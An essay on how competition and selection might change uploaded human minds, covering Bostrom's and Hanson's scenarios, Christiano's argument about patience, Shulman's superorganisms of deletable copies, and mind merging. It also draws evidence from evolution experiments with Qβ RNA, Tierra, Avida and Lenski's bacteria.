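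Cheerfulness has served humans well, so it might also be useful to uploads. But it may have helped humans mainly to make friends, by showing that a person was healthy, popular and confident about the future. If so, evolution has made people more cheerful than is best for getting things done. Bostrom suggests that happy workers might waste energy on fanciful ideas, while anxious ones concentrated on avoiding mistakes. At worst, an upload's life might be like running flat out on a steep treadmill, with the next break due in 49 years, when the upload is also due to die. At best, joyful eagerness would be the most productive state, and uploads would work in splendid virtual palaces, since scenery would take few resources to create. He doesn't claim to know which is closer to the truth.

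Hanson took a more cheerful view in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's post about this part of the book. He wrote that poor uploads would not have to suffer pain, hunger, cold or sickness, and that their surroundings would look very luxurious to us. Another commenter replied that they could have luxury only if it did not distract them from their work, because uploads that were indifferent to it would do better. That still leaves room for a good deal of luxury, such as a pleasant view that an upload rarely stops to look at.

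The post also quotes Hanson's advice to people who find such descendants repellent. He compares these people to parents thinking of disowning a child, and asks them first to find out what their descendants enjoy and take pride in. That would be good advice if the workers' feelings had developed in the ordinary way, but it is less helpful if employers set them, because a worker who has been made proud of her job will say that she is proud of it. She may really be happy, but her approval tells us little about whether she has lost anything.

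Bostrom thinks pleasure and pain might both disappear in the longer run. Artificial minds might choose actions by explicitly calculating how well each one serves their goals, without needing to feel anything. Uploads might become like these minds after enough modifications. The joyless workers of the second future would then be unconscious, like the workers of the first, even though they had not outsourced any mental functions.

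### One visible loss or a million small ones

Some of these losses would be easier to prevent than others. Peter McCluskey considers two extremes. What we care about might disappear in one identifiable step, such as an edit that removes consciousness, or it might consist of many little things that disappear one by one.

People could refuse to take any harmful step if they agreed on what mattered and could tell which uploads still had it, but neither condition is certain to hold. For instance, if consciousness has no observable effects, nobody will ever know that it has gone. McCluskey also suspects that some of the concern is shallow. He says that people who worry that cameras will steal their souls tend to lose interest in their souls once cameras become useful to them.

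Small losses are harder to prevent because each may be part of a good trade. McCluskey already leaves navigation to a GPS device. He imagines giving up a millionth of the features he cares about to double the rest. Twenty such trades would remove only 0.002% of those features and multiply what remained about a million times. Each would be hard to refuse, and there is no obvious place to stop. After enough of them, it might be hard to say how much of him was left.

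Selection would take a long time to remove such small features one at a time. Suppose dropping one gives an upload an advantage of one millionth per round of copying. If the variant starts as one upload in a million, it needs nearly 14 million rounds to reach half the population, or about 38,000 years at one round a day. A lineage that drops 10,000 such features at once has a 1% advantage and reaches half the population in under four years. Competition would therefore act much faster on the willingness to make many of these bargains than on any one feature.

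### The limits that kept people human

Few of these bargains are available today. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala argues that human nature has lasted because people could not change certain things about themselves. He draws a comparison with fish that move into a dark cave and lose their sight within a few thousand years, because fish that spend no energy on useless eyes do better. Storytelling, friendship, empathy and mourning are found all over the world, but Sotala thinks they depend on conditions that technology could remove.

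Two of the conditions on Sotala's list currently prevent Bostrom's futures. People cannot yet outsource all their thinking, and employers cannot copy the best workers. People also have separate minds, which future technology might join, and desires that they cannot rewrite. We might still recognise our descendants as human if one of these limits disappeared. If enough of them disappeared, Sotala expects that minds that used their new freedom would replace those that didn't. He regards this as inevitable given time, which is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's.

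The cave fish support only part of this argument. Darkness made their eyes useless, but Sotala says selection removed them because they also used a lot of resources. A useless trait that uses almost no resources can last a long time, particularly in uploads, which can avoid the copying errors that gradually spoil unused organs in animals. We would need to know how many resources each human trait uses in an upload and how much it still contributes, and he does not try to estimate either.

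His predictions also conflict with one another. He thinks people who could rewrite their desires might slip into what is in effect a pleasure loop, but people in such a loop would compete poorly against the tireless workers he also expects. Removing a limit allows many new kinds of mind, most of which would not compete well. In the comments, a reader adds that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction, and that life as we know it is often hard. Some of human nature may not be worth keeping.

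### Christiano's case for patience

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in 2013 that it is a mistake to expect competition to leave only selfishness. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) reconstructs his argument in order to criticise it.

Suppose one lineage wants to fill the universe with happy people, and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first spent everything on happiness now, the second would expand unchecked. By its own standards, the first would do better to survive, defend itself and gather resources as its rival does, and spend them on happiness later. Anyone who cares about the far future has the same reason to do this, whatever they want it to contain. In a line that Crawford quotes, Christiano writes that "what natural selection selects for is patience." Competition would favour lineages willing to wait over those that wanted their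 rewards now, and selfish lineages would have no advantage over generous ones.

History doesn't look like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals rarely work backwards from a distant goal to decide what to do today, so evolution had to give them immediate drives that led them to multiply. People can plan further ahead, but they cannot reliably pass on their goals, because their children have values of their own. Even a foundation set up for a particular purpose has to hire new staff, and over the generations its values drift back towards those of the people it can hire. Minds that could choose their successors' values would not have this problem, so the values of those who cared most about the future would spread.

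A numerical example shows how much patience could matter. Two lineages start with one unit of wealth each. The savers reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 10% a period. The spenders use a little of theirs for concerts each period, so it grows by 9%.

| Periods | Savers' wealth divided by spenders' wealth | Spenders' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 500 | 96 | 1% |
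| 1,000 | about 9,000 | 0.01% |

After 100 periods the spenders have about 5,500 times their original wealth, so they are losing only in their share of the total.

The savers might love concerts just as much. If growth ends after 100 periods because there is nothing left to expand into, they can spend all of their 13,781 units on music. The spenders will have used 614 units on concerts by then and have 5,529 left, for a total of 6,143. By waiting, the savers can have more than twice as many concerts. McCluskey similarly says of Bostrom's second future that once uploads have turned all the matter they can reach into efficient computers, they will have no good reason to keep working and can devote their resources to fun.

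If Christiano is right, someone who visited the savers while growth continued would see only work and might wrongly conclude that they no longer cared about music. Bostrom considers the possibility that some eudaemonic agents would survive only by suppressing their inclinations forever, whereas in Christiano's version they would do so only until growth ended.

Christiano is optimistic about what patient people would eventually do with their wealth. He expects their long-term wishes to resemble the moral views people express today. After they bargained with one another, the result might be ten times worse than the future he would choose, but probably not a thousand times worse.

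### Patient fanatics and cautious altruists

Patience can serve terrible aims. Crawford points out that religious and political fanatics also care intensely about the distant future, and he uses the replicator equation to show what they could do to Christiano's forecast. This standard formula gives the change in a group's share of a population:

rate of change of share = share × (group's growth rate − population's average growth rate)

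In one of his examples, people who care about the far future and have roughly Christiano's values start as 1% of the population, with a growth rate of 1.5. Fanatics start as 0.2%, with a rate of 1.8, and the short-sighted majority has a rate of 1. The people with Christiano's values peak at just over 20% of the population, when fanatics already make up about half, and then decline.

Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. But fanaticism has spread quickly in frightened and unstable societies, and he thinks nobody can say which group would grow faster in the long run. He also doubts that people who care about the far future would always have more influence than those who don't. Someone who cares about trillions of future lives, and knows how little she can foresee, has good reason to avoid drastic or irreversible actions, while someone who only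 wants power for himself may be less careful, and his actions could still affect the world for centuries.

Fanatics are a serious problem for Christiano's optimism but much less so for his claim about patience. A world they controlled might be cruel, but it would not necessarily resemble either of Bostrom's futures, since its inhabitants could be conscious and care passionately about things other than work.

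### Rivals with nothing to save for

A patient lineage keeps up with its rivals by doing whatever they do. Carlsmith describes a kind of rival it could not copy, the "locust", which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A lineage that wanted to use the galaxy for concerts could not do the same without destroying what it came for. It could not negotiate a slower race either, because locusts want to burn galaxies.

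Whether burning a galaxy would help depends on the physics of space travel, in which Carlsmith claims no expertise. He also mentions more ordinary handicaps: good agents may refuse to lie or steal, have frail people to protect, and spend resources on keeping their values from changing while their rivals don't.

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson thinks selection would eventually produce minds that directly value having more descendants. He expects this simple, conscious desire to work better than humans' messy inherited drives when environments vary. He thinks both biological and artificial minds would evolve this way under almost any government. For example, if an authority decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those best at winning its approval. People can still pursue their current values, but Hanson warns that behaviour like theirs will make up a declining share of all behaviour.

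Hanson and Christiano expect competing lineages to behave much the same way but disagree about what those lineages would ultimately want. As long as music lovers save and reproduce exactly as the descendants Hanson predicts do, selection cannot favour one over the other. Hanson says that evolved values only have to produce roughly the same behaviour as a desire for descendants. His prediction can come true only if loving music puts a lineage at some disadvantage. The music lovers might occasionally give in and buy a ticket, or spend resources on ensuring that their copies still loved music. McCluskey, who is fairly relaxed about hard-working futures, worries that even storing the instructions for enjoying things could be a disadvantage over enough rounds of copying.

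The disagreement also depends on whether competition ends. If it does, the music lovers can finally spend their savings. Otherwise, they must keep waiting or start spending, which shrinks their share. Hanson allows that maximising reproduction may also serve other values under some stable conditions, but he thinks those conditions may be hard to maintain for long.

### Whether postponed values survive the wait

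Even without locusts, the music lovers might change while they waited. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents would keep their values forever, since learning and new abilities could change those values in ways nobody predicted. If some agents stopped being eudaemonic, at least as many others would have to become eudaemonic to make up for the loss.

Suppose a lineage has a 1% chance in each period of permanently losing its love of music. The chance that it still loves music is 37% after 100 periods and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

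Waiting can still be the better choice despite this risk, because the spenders face it too. If both lineages have a 1% risk and growth ends after 100 periods, the savers spend an average of 5,044 units on concerts they still enjoy, compared with 2,280 for the spenders. But a lineage that never hears music may be more likely to lose its taste for it. If going without raises the savers' risk to 2%, their average falls to 1,828 units, and they would have done better to go to concerts from the start.

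Savers who lost their love of music would still beat the spenders. They would reach the end of growth with the same fortune but no wish to spend it on concerts. Uploads could guard against this by archiving a music lover at the beginning and waking her when growth ended. But the lineage's members would then have to give her their wealth, and after so many periods of saving, they might not want to.

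## Carl Shulman's groups of copies that accept deletion

A lineage that saves for centuries needs members who will put off their own enjoyment. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, thinks competition would favour groups of related uploads in which every member is ready to accept even deletion for the group's shared aims. He calls such a group a superorganism and expects these groups to make up most of the population unless a world authority controls evolution.

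Biology gives some reason to take this seriously. Under a rule W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Relatedness is a half for full siblings and 1 for exact copies, so selection could favour an upload who gives up her life whenever her copies gain more than one life in total. The cells of a human body are almost genetically identical, and nearly all of them work for the body and die with it.

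### How deletion raises output

People are tired, distracted, bored or asleep for much of their lives. Shulman suggests saving an upload's state at regular intervals and finding the moment when she worked best. An operator starts a copy from that saved state for each short job and deletes the copy when the job is done. The same computer then runs a fresh copy for the next job. If a job needs background knowledge, one copy learns it first, and the operator saves that copy's state and uses it to start copies for each part of the work.

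Shulman thinks that deleting each copy after its task and starting a fresh one might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. An upload who works a 12-hour day at 88% of her best does the equivalent of 10.6 peak hours of work a day. Copies that are always at their peak do 24 on the same computer, or 2.3 times as much. If each job takes half an hour, the operator deletes 48 copies a day.

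A copy who wants to go on living would rather escape than finish the job. She could not afford to retire instead, because half an hour's work at a dollar an hour earns 50 cents, and even retirement at a thousandth of human speed would require $876 in savings.

Training is a second use for copies. Like Hanson, Shulman expects operators to train many copies in different ways and keep the best. He adds that the operator could start another round from the best and would delete the rest. The operator could also try changes to the software that imitate drugs or brain surgery, though Shulman expects most of these to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Gains from training accumulate, while keeping copies always working at their peak multiplies output only once. If each round improved output by 1%, output would double after 70 rounds. If each round lasted one subjective year and the copies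 ran at a thousand times human speed, 70 rounds would take less than four weeks.

A lineage that refused to delete its failures would soon be supporting millions of people who could not earn enough to cover their upkeep. Some training methods would work only on the person they were developed for, so a rival lineage could not borrow them and would have to run its own experiments and delete its own failures.

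The third use is to stop values from changing. Before relying on a saved state, an operator could put its copies through psychological tests and staged temptations, and inspect their software as they responded. Every copy later made from that state would start with the same loyalties. Experience might change those loyalties, but it would have little time to do so in members who accept deletion after a short time.

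If every hour of experience carried a one-in-a-million chance of turning an official against her group, about 35% of officials would turn within fifty years. If an operator replaced each official every hour with a fresh copy from a saved state, a government of a billion officials would contain about 500 disloyal ones at any moment, each with less than an hour to act. But resets would not fix a fault in the saved state, because every copy would have it.

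Copies that share stable aims could also keep agreements without courts. If a lineage trains a better worker and then copies her without limit, her wages fall to subsistence and the lineage earns little from the improvement. Patents might help, but uploaded labour would be very tempting to pirate. Members of a superorganism could agree to limit their numbers and spend the profits on more experiments.

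### Why a small lead is enough

In Hanson's economy, where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a rival lineage that produced 2% more would leave ordinary uploads losing about 2 cents an hour. An upload who had saved a year's running costs could cover that loss for about fifty subjective years. At a thousand times human speed, her savings would run out in less than three weeks, or in about 16 hours if her rivals produced 2.3 times as much.

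A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman argues that countries that allowed them might then overtake it economically. Suppose a country that allowed them began with 1% of world output and doubled its economy every month, while the rest of the world's economy doubled every two months. It would have half of world output after about thirteen months. The other countries might drop their bans to keep up, or they might lose a war to it.

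### What would make someone accept deletion

Shulman doesn't think members need any particular motive, and he finds suitable motives in people alive today. Some people have unusual views about survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is whether some future person is psychologically connected or continuous with you, rather than whether that person is strictly you. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering yesterday's breakfast, while continuity means overlapping chains of such links, which can join a woman of seventy to a childhood she has mostly forgotten.

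Parfit's best-known example is a teletransporter, a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Bourget and Chalmers asked 931 philosophers about it in a 2009 survey. The whole question, as Carroll noted in *Who Are You?* (2009), was "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?" Of those surveyed, 337 chose or leaned towards survival, and 290 chose or leaned towards death. A 2020 follow-up asked a broader group of philosophers the same question, and also asked some of them about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

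| Case | You survive | You die | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Digital emulation, 2020 | 28% | 54% | 18% |

The "other" column for 2009 includes people who skipped the question or did not know the example, whereas the 2020 figures exclude them. Among those who picked a side, 54% chose survival in 2009 and 47% in 2020. Philosophers disagree about survival, but a superorganism needs only one suitable founder, and people who volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain would be more likely than most philosophers to think they will survive it.

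The survey is still weaker evidence about deletion than it seems. Someone who steps out of a teletransporter remembers stepping in, but when an operator deletes a worker after half an hour, nobody is left who remembers that half hour, because her replacement starts from the earlier saved state. As Shulman points out, the replacement is a sibling, and the survey asked only about descendants. He suggests that people who care about psychological similarity might regard the deletion as no worse than waking after a night of drinking with no memory of it.

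That comparison is convincing for a copy who has existed for half an hour, but less so for an older one. A copy who has spent ten years in a training experiment may have new friends and new convictions, all of which would disappear with her. Deletion is therefore harder to accept after such an experiment than after a short job. A copy may also believe that she survives deletion and still not feel calm five minutes before it.

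*You Survive Teletransportation* argues that teletransportation does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary survival, and that this may mean we have little self-interested reason to care about surviving at all. An upload who held this more drastic view could accept deletion without thinking of her siblings as herself.

Other people might accept deletion for a cause, whatever they think about survival. Shulman writes that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who cares only about doing good might agree to be replaced by a copy who would do more. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine such values with relaxed views about identity and a talent for the work.

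Selfish people would be less useful to copy than they seem, because their copies would be selfish too. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* suggested that egoists who do not identify with their copies would agree to copying with almost no assurances about the copies' treatment, but each copy would care a great deal about her own treatment. Shulman sees a way around this for an upload who cares about her future selves. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she has a reason to train them to care about each other.

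### Whether such minds are still human

Superorganisms would at first keep human motivations and take some of them to an extreme. Soldiers, parents and martyrs already give up their lives for others, and most people accept forgetting most of what happens to them. A copy saved on a good morning would still love her husband and enjoy a joke. If her operator let her run for an evening instead of deleting her, she would probably phone her husband. Regular resets would protect these feelings from boredom and the effects of great age.

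Her life would still contain very little of what those feelings are for. She could miss her husband for half an hour but never have dinner with him. Her fear of death is less likely to survive than her affections, because it directly interferes with her work. A brave soldier overcomes that fear, whereas repeated rounds of training might remove it. Once operators are choosing among millions of altered copies by output alone, nothing in Shulman's mechanism would make them stop at removing the fear of death.

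### War, tyranny and restraint

Shulman uses a hypothetical war to show how differently a superorganism might view its losses. Two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the aggressor's inhabitants. Striking would be a disaster for self-concerned individuals, who would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would consider the deaths no worse than the deletions it carries out every day, because it could run replacements on new hardware built partly with the spoils of war. If its economy doubled every month, its population could recover in a little over three months.

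This undermines deterrence that relies on threatening to kill people. But retaliation aimed at a superorganism's archives could still destroy the saved states it needed for recovery, and a third power might attack while 90% of its members were missing. The example is most convincing if there are exactly two powers, the retaliation misses the archives, and the aggressor does not aim to preserve its individual members' lives.

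Shulman's first conclusion about humanity's long-term prospects is that superorganisms would make it easier for a singleton with terrible values to take over and last. Human tyrants eventually die, and their soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. A regime could instead staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one reliable person, perhaps one for every other resident, and replace them before any had second thoughts. Shulman notes that the same methods could enforce a liberal democratic constitution.

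Shulman also concludes that superorganisms would reduce the danger of unrestrained competition. Without some authority, lineages would be under pressure to adopt any change that raised output, even one that risked insanity or altered values. Superorganisms that could trust their own members might police one another and form a government able to prevent such changes. But competition might produce inhuman values before they succeeded, so Shulman wants people to choose and test the first uploads for benevolence.

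Nobody can say which effect would be larger without knowing whose values the first dominant group would have. Good values would help only if they were in place early, because the resets that keep a government from decaying would also keep it from improving.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that uploads would coordinate somewhat better than people do, but sees no reason for them to form groups that span a civilisation. Organisms and human institutions have closely shared values on small scales and much less so on larger ones. For example, the values of one brain's parts are more closely aligned than those of a family's members, and a firm's employees share values more closely than a nation's citizens do. He thinks we would see more large-scale agreement if it were easy to achieve.

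Shared values also help coordination less than Shulman supposes. Two copies with identical aims might both rush to the same fire and leave another burning, while property, contracts and trade already let people with different aims work together. Hanson points out that farmers have long starved when they could not get enough food from their land. Similarly, an upload could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay. Some selection would favour uploads who accept such terms peacefully, but they would not need to be devoted to a superorganism. Uploads would need property rights anyway to protect them from other lineages.

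This is a good answer to much of what Shulman says about productivity, since an operator can stop a program whether or not the copy still agrees. But the peak copy faces deletion however well she does, whereas the farmer starves if he fails. If she has changed her mind, she may spend her last half hour pleading or sabotaging the work. So contracts would work better for some jobs than others, and for the difficult ones an employer would still prefer people who don't mind being deleted.

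Hanson's more fundamental objection is that values in a brain may not be separable from skills, habits and memories. He thinks Shulman pictures values as a small file that many parts of a large mind could share using almost no resources. If parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with everything else, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

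Resets avoid this problem by copying the whole mind, values included, but they also discard whatever the copies have learned. Hanson bases another objection on this loss. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to combine what they know. If a superorganism relies on one saved state, it has to choose the copy that is best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Suppose that copy does 80 units of work an hour at each of ten jobs, and a specialist in each job does 90. At subsistence wages, the specialists would take every job.

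A superorganism could keep ten specialists' saved states and update them regularly. Each update would preserve what a copy had learned, along with any change in her values. The group would then have to choose between keeping its values fixed and keeping its workers up to date. A copy could ease this problem by leaving written instructions for her replacement before deletion, but reading them would not give the replacement skills that require practice, such as surgery.

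Hanson expects uploads to settle for moderate-sized groups, in which workers who do similar jobs are copies of one highly trained person and find it a little easier to agree. He adds that evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teams, so adapting them further for teamwork would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Neither he nor Shulman estimates how large these losses would be. Their predictions are fairly close for workplaces and differ most for armies and governments.

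### Minds that merge

If a copy could pass her knowledge directly into another mind, it would not be lost when she was deleted. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe how separate minds might share memories or become one. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and when surgeons cut them, each half seems to have its own attention and knowledge. Sotala and Valpola suggest that joining two brains with a similar number of fibres might therefore produce one mind with access to both sets of memories, although the electrode array they cite had only 96 contacts.

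Sotala and Valpola would rather join people through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain. At first the brain and the device could not interpret each other's signals. Each part of the cortex already learns to interpret signals from its neighbours, and they expect it to learn the device's signals in the same way, over days, months or perhaps years. Memories would gradually spread into the exocortex, as they already move between brain regions, and the exocortex might take over as the brain aged. Two people could then connect their devices.

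This depends on the cortex using roughly one method for every kind of information. The evidence includes an experiment in which surgeons rerouted nerve fibres from young animals' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, which then developed visual representations. An exocortex would also have to imitate how brain regions compete to decide what gets attention. Uploads would need no surgery. If one computer ran both Albert and Bob, connecting a neuron of Albert's to one of Bob's might be no different from connecting two of Albert's. The two would still have to learn what each other's signals meant, but nobody would have to average the strengths of their synapses.

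The main incentive to merge is knowledge. An economist who merged with a physicist might notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Sotala and Valpola also think a mind with several streams of attention could do several things at once and remember all of them. Merging would also discourage free-riding, because a single mind can't gain by leaving work to others as a member of a large group does.

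Allies might merge their minds to make betrayal impossible. Sotala and Valpola imagine a mind devoted to Finland's economic interests joining one devoted to Sweden's, since the two goals rarely conflict. But two communists might merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could also build a flawed mind and send it to join. Many people would refuse to merge because they value their privacy, have promised to keep other people's secrets, or want to remain themselves.

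Superorganisms would be well placed to learn how to merge minds safely, because they could try it on copies and delete the failures. Competition might then favour people who don't mind losing their separate identity. Sotala and Valpola give an example of how strong such selection could be. If the best worker in a field is 0.1% more effective than the second best and is willing to be copied without limit, every employer might choose her, and she could end up with millions of times as many copies as her rival. This assumes employers can detect so small a difference. If individual output varies by about 10%, a reliable test would need roughly 160,000 copies of each worker, which would be worth paying for only in a large profession.

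Zohny and Savulescu describe a spectrum of merging, from loosely connected pairs to fully merged minds. A light connection between two friends could leave both recognisably human. At the fully merged end, Sotala and Valpola compare minds to bacteria, which swap genes without preserving their own genetic identity. If minds traded memories as freely, it might make more sense to count goals than people. A goal of making as many copies as possible would then have an advantage over, say, protecting a particular landmark.

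Fully merging two minds would threaten motives that deletion leaves intact. Love, rivalry and the wish for a colleague's respect all require another person, and two people who merge no longer have each other. Sharing memories would be less drastic if skills could pass between minds without desires. Shulman's copies could then pass on what they had learned before they were deleted, and resets would no longer hold their group back. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether this is possible. If Hanson is right that values are mixed up with everything else in a mind, an economist who absorbed a physicist's knowledge would start to want some of what the physicist wanted.

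## What experiments with fast evolution show

Nobody has watched a population of uploads evolve, so Hanson, Bostrom and Shulman all had to infer what competition would do from what it would reward. Biologists and computer scientists have watched competition act on much simpler things, such as viral RNA, short computer programs and bacteria, which go through hundreds or thousands of generations in days or years. None of these has human motives, so the experiments can't show directly whether uploads would lose theirs. But they do show which outcomes need only copying and competition, and how a population can destroy itself even though the better competitor wins at every step.

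### RNA rewarded only for speed

Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, has genes made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. They code for the virus's coat and for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to this RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible. They put it in a test tube with purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA, gave the enzyme 20 minutes to make copies, and moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They repeated this through 75 tubes, eventually cutting the time to 5 minutes so that the molecules that finished first were most likely to reach the next tube. The copying time totaled less than 14 hours.

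After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer infect bacteria. By the ninth, none of it was the original size, and by the 74th it had lost 83% of its length. The enzyme was then producing RNA 2.6 times as fast as at the start. Since each molecule was 17% as long, new molecules appeared about 15 times as fast (2.6 / 0.17).

Mills and colleagues point out that the enzyme cannot finish copying random fragments of the viral RNA, so the survivors were not just scraps of it. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises. Spiegelman's group also repeated the experiment with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three small mutations and resisted the chemical better. So the RNA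 had no general tendency to get simpler, but adapted to the conditions in the test tube by losing genes it did not need there and acquiring mutations that helped it resist the chemical.

Uploads would also have their copying done for them. An upload could lose its wish for children and still be copied just as often, much as the RNA could do without the gene for replicase because the experimenters supplied the enzyme. This is the closest laboratory parallel to Bostrom's future in which minds hand over one function after another. But uploads would be under much weaker pressure to get shorter. The RNA spent nearly all the time that mattered being copied, whereas an upload that takes 45 minutes to copy and then works for years would gain almost nothing from a shorter file. Competition would act more strongly on anything that used up running time.

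### Programs that lived off other programs

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a virtual computer he designed for programs that copy themselves. Its memory usually held 60,000 instructions. He started it with one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. The copies competed for memory and processor time. Whenever the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, generally the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Mutations were random changes to single bits.

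The first program and its descendants filled the available memory after about 400,000 instructions. Parasites typically appeared within a few million instructions, or a few minutes on Ray's larger computers. A single changed bit could produce a parasite. The change turned the label on the program's copying routine into the label that marked the program's end, so the mutant measured its own length as 45 instructions and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra allowed programs to run, though not overwrite, one another's code, so they could use a neighbour's copying routine. They reproduced faster than their hosts because they were shorter.

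The parasites did not wipe out the hosts, because when hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and the reaper removed them. The hosts then recovered and the cycle began again. *RNA World Modeling* describes similar swings in a test tube where some RNA molecules coded for a replicase and others were parasites on it.

Some of Ray's hosts later evolved resistance, and a new parasite of 51 instructions got around it. Other programs captured the processor time of any parasite that used their code, and they drove the parasites extinct. The remaining programs were closely related, and cooperative programs of 61 instructions soon evolved from them. These could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each relied on a neighbour to pass control back to it. Cheats of 27 instructions then got in between the neighbours and intercepted control as it passed.

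Shulman expects related copies to cooperate unusually well. Tierra partly supports him, since cooperation evolved there when the programs were close relatives, but their relatedness did not protect them against a mutant. A superorganism that reset its members to a saved state would delete most such mutants, and nothing in Tierra could do that.

Parasites could help preserve variety. Ray switched off mutation and put hosts of 20 different sizes together. After 30 million instructions, only eight sizes were left. When he added a parasite to the same community, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million. A parasite that does best on the most common hosts stops any one type from taking over. Something similar might happen among uploads if thieves or pirates concentrated on the biggest lineages.

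In *Evolutionary Optimization*, Ray (1995) tested how small the programs would get by running Tierra at eight mutation rates for 500 million instructions each. Competition made the programs shorter in every run. The shortest had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles to copy itself, compared with 839 for the original. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions. Chance determined where a run stopped, since runs that differed only in their random numbers ended at different lengths.

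The community often died out at the two highest mutation rates, which affected at least half the programs in every generation. In Ray's earlier work, two communities died out after their programs grew from around 400 instructions to 700 or more. The mutation rate per instruction stayed the same, so longer programs had more errors per copy, and the last survivors produced only sterile offspring.

### When slower programs win

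In Tierra, a fast copier usually beat a slow one. In Avida, a later system of the same kind, a high mutation rate could reverse this. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, took 40 different programs and let two populations evolve from each, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower program won once the rate was high enough.

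The slower programs outcompeted the faster ones because mutations did them less harm. Suppose a fast program makes 1.5 copies in the time a robust one takes to make one, and that 90% of mutations ruin a copy of the fast program but only 50% ruin a copy of the robust one. If each copy has U mutations on average, the share of copies that aren't ruined is e^(−0.9U) for the fast program and e^(−0.5U) for the robust one.

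| Mutations per copy (U) | Working copies of the fast program | Working copies of the robust program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the winner changes. Wilke and colleagues call the result "survival of the flattest". On a graph of fitness, the fast program sits on a narrow peak, where almost any mutation lowers its fitness, and the robust one sits on a lower but flatter hill, where mutations do less harm.

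Checksums would keep uploads near the top of this table, where the fast program wins. Accurate copying would therefore remove one of the pressures that favour robust minds. But a checksum protects a file only during copying, and experience changes a mind while it runs. If these changes make a very productive lineage break down more often, a slower but more robust one might still outcompete it.

### How mutation rates themselves evolve

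A population needs some mutations to adapt, but natural selection can push the mutation rate too low for long-term adaptation. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) showed this with evolving programs in Avida, in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*. They first held the rate constant for about 15,000 generations and found that populations adapted best with around 4.6 mutations per program per generation. Then they let the rate evolve. Whether it started above or below the best value, it ended far below it, and the programs' final fitness was orders of magnitude lower than at the best fixed rate.

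Clune and colleagues also had programs with the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs that never mutated drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations, even though they could no longer adapt. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and they do their harm immediately, while a helpful one may not appear for a long time.

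The outcome depended on how long a helpful mutation took to appear. In a simplified version of Avida, selection found nearly the best mutation rate when each improvement was one small step from the last. It failed when programs had to get worse before they could get better. This is a reason to doubt that competition would preserve experimentation among uploads. A lineage that spent a tenth of its income on trying new kinds of mind would be at a disadvantage until one of them succeeded, and with wages near subsistence it could not sustain that disadvantage for long.

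Bacteria have gone wrong in the other direction, by evolving much higher mutation rates. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor and began moving a sample of each to fresh food every day. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that they have evolved for more than 73,000 generations. Lecture slides by Sniegowski (2017) give their average gain in fitness as 37% after 2,000 generations and 70% after 20,000, so progress slowed greatly. Three of the populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times the normal rate, after 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500 generations, and more populations did so later. At six or seven generations a day, the first took about a year.

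These bacteria had defects in the machinery that repairs DNA. Such a defect usually does not help a bacterium directly. It causes many harmful mutations and a few helpful ones. Because Lenski's bacteria do not exchange genes, a helpful mutation is inherited along with the defect that produced it. When the descendants of a bacterium with such a mutation take over the population, they all have faulty repair, a process biologists call hitchhiking.

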